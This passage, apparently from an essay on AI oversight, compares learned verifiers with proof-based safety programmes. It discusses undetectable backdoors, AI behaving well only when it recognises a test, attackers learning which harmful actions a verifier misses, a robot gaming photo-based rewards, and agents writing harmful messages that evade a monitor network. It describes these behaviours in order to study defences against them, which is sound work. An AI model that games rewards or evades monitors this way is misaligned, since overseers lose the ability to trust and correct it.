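The programme built on learned verifiers needs no model of the world and no formal specification. People can recognize a misleading summary or a reckless plan without being able to define either. If they can judge such outputs consistently, developers can train a verifier on their judgments. The same network can then judge both legal arguments and maintenance plans.

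A learned verifier could even have helped with the tank. If the maintenance log recorded that the valve had started to drip, the kernel would not take this into account, because the log isn't part of the world model. A learned verifier that read the log along with the controller's plan might detect that the tank could overflow, even if nobody had told it to look for leaks, but there is no guarantee that it would.

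Supporters also expect learned verifiers to improve with the models they supervise. A better language model can usually assess more subjects and longer arguments, so developers get a better verifier without writing new rules. The programming experiment fits this expectation, since the generator did well with the larger verifier but went wrong with the smaller one.

The hardest part of the programme is supervising work that people can't judge. Its supporters point out that criticizing an answer is often easier than producing one, so an AI can search for errors and show them to a person, who only has to confirm them. In debate, a related proposal, two AI systems defend opposite answers and keep narrowing their disagreement until a person can settle the remaining point. Another proposal is to divide a large task into pieces small enough for people to judge, train AI assistants on those pieces,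 and use the assistants to help people judge larger pieces.

### The case against learned verifiers

The main objection is that none of this limits what happens in the worst case. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also cite research showing that someone can give a model a backdoor that is practically impossible to detect without knowing its trigger. A system could behave well whenever it recognizes a test. They rank natural-language specifications interpreted by a black-box AI among the weakest kinds.

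Supporters can reply that safety often doesn't require catching every bad action. Suppose a verifier catches 70% of harmful actions, and a dangerous plan needs five of them. If the misses are independent, all five get past the verifier only about 0.24% of the time, and one detection may be enough to shut the system down. This argument is good when the attacker is clumsy, but a capable attacker would learn which actions the verifier misses and build its plan from those, so the misses would not be independent.

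Judges and generators also make many of the same mistakes, as when NVIDIA's system unanimously approved one of its own false proofs. The overlap may be even larger when a developer uses one model as both generator and judge. Developers can reduce the overlap by training the judge on different data or giving it information that the generator can't control, such as test results and records of what an agent did. They can also train the judge against generators that try to fool it, as in a prover–verifier game. But they can't assume that these measures have worked until they test for joint failures.

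The most serious objection to learned verifiers is that they are trained on outputs people have judged, but are most needed for outputs people can't judge. DeepSeek could confirm that its automatic labels were reliable because mathematicians could still read the proofs. Nobody could make an equivalent check if a future AI proposed a new kind of reactor that no engineer understood.

Even unlimited data may not solve this. Dalrymple and colleagues note that several goals can fit the same human judgments equally well. Suppose people reward a cleaning robot based on photographs of the room. Cleaning the room and making it look clean in photographs earn the same reward, so the labels can't distinguish between the two goals. A capable robot might discover that making the room look clean takes less work.

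Developers can test the replies to this objection in advance. They can give a difficult question to people who lack the expertise to answer it, let an AI help them judge proposed answers, and compare their verdicts with those of experts. If AI help makes the non-experts nearly as accurate as the experts, that is evidence that the method can extend human judgment, but only on questions that some people can already answer and with AI assistants that aren't trying to mislead them.

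### The two programmes compared

| | Proof-based programme | Learned-verifier programme |
|---|---|---|
| What has a guarantee | The specification, within the world model | No worst-case guarantee, only an estimated error rate |
| Over which inputs | Every input and behaviour that the model allows | Inputs similar to those in the tests |
| What people must trust | The world model, specification, checker, hardware and sensors | The labels, the tests and the network's resistance to attack |
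| What a failure looks like | A valid proof that leaves out a leak or a kind of harm | A bad output that is convincing enough to get a high score |
| Who would notice | A monitor, if the sensors show something the model rules out; otherwise the people affected | Someone who can judge the output independently, if such a person exists |
| What more capable AI does | Makes proofs cheaper and models better, but finds more ways to attack what the model omits | Makes judges better, but also makes the generator's errors and deceptions harder to detect |

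So far, more capable AI has helped the proof-based programme much more with proofs than with models of the physical world. Its effect on learned verification depends on whether verifiers improve faster than generators learn to fool them. No general argument settles this in advance, which is a reason to keep measuring both as they improve.

The programmes also overlap more than the table suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a specification to use a neural network for a concept that nobody can define. For example, a formal rule might forbid an agent from sending any message that a network scores as probably harmful. We can then prove that the agent obeys the rule, but an agent that learns to write harmful messages that the network scores low would also obey it.

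Proofs could also protect the learned verifier. At the water company, a formal proof could show that no command reaches the valve without the verifier's approval, that the AI can't alter the verifier or its records, and that the controller never opens the valve above 900 millimetres. The AI could still persuade the verifier to approve a bad command, but it couldn't bypass the verifier as long as the software and hardware matched the proof.
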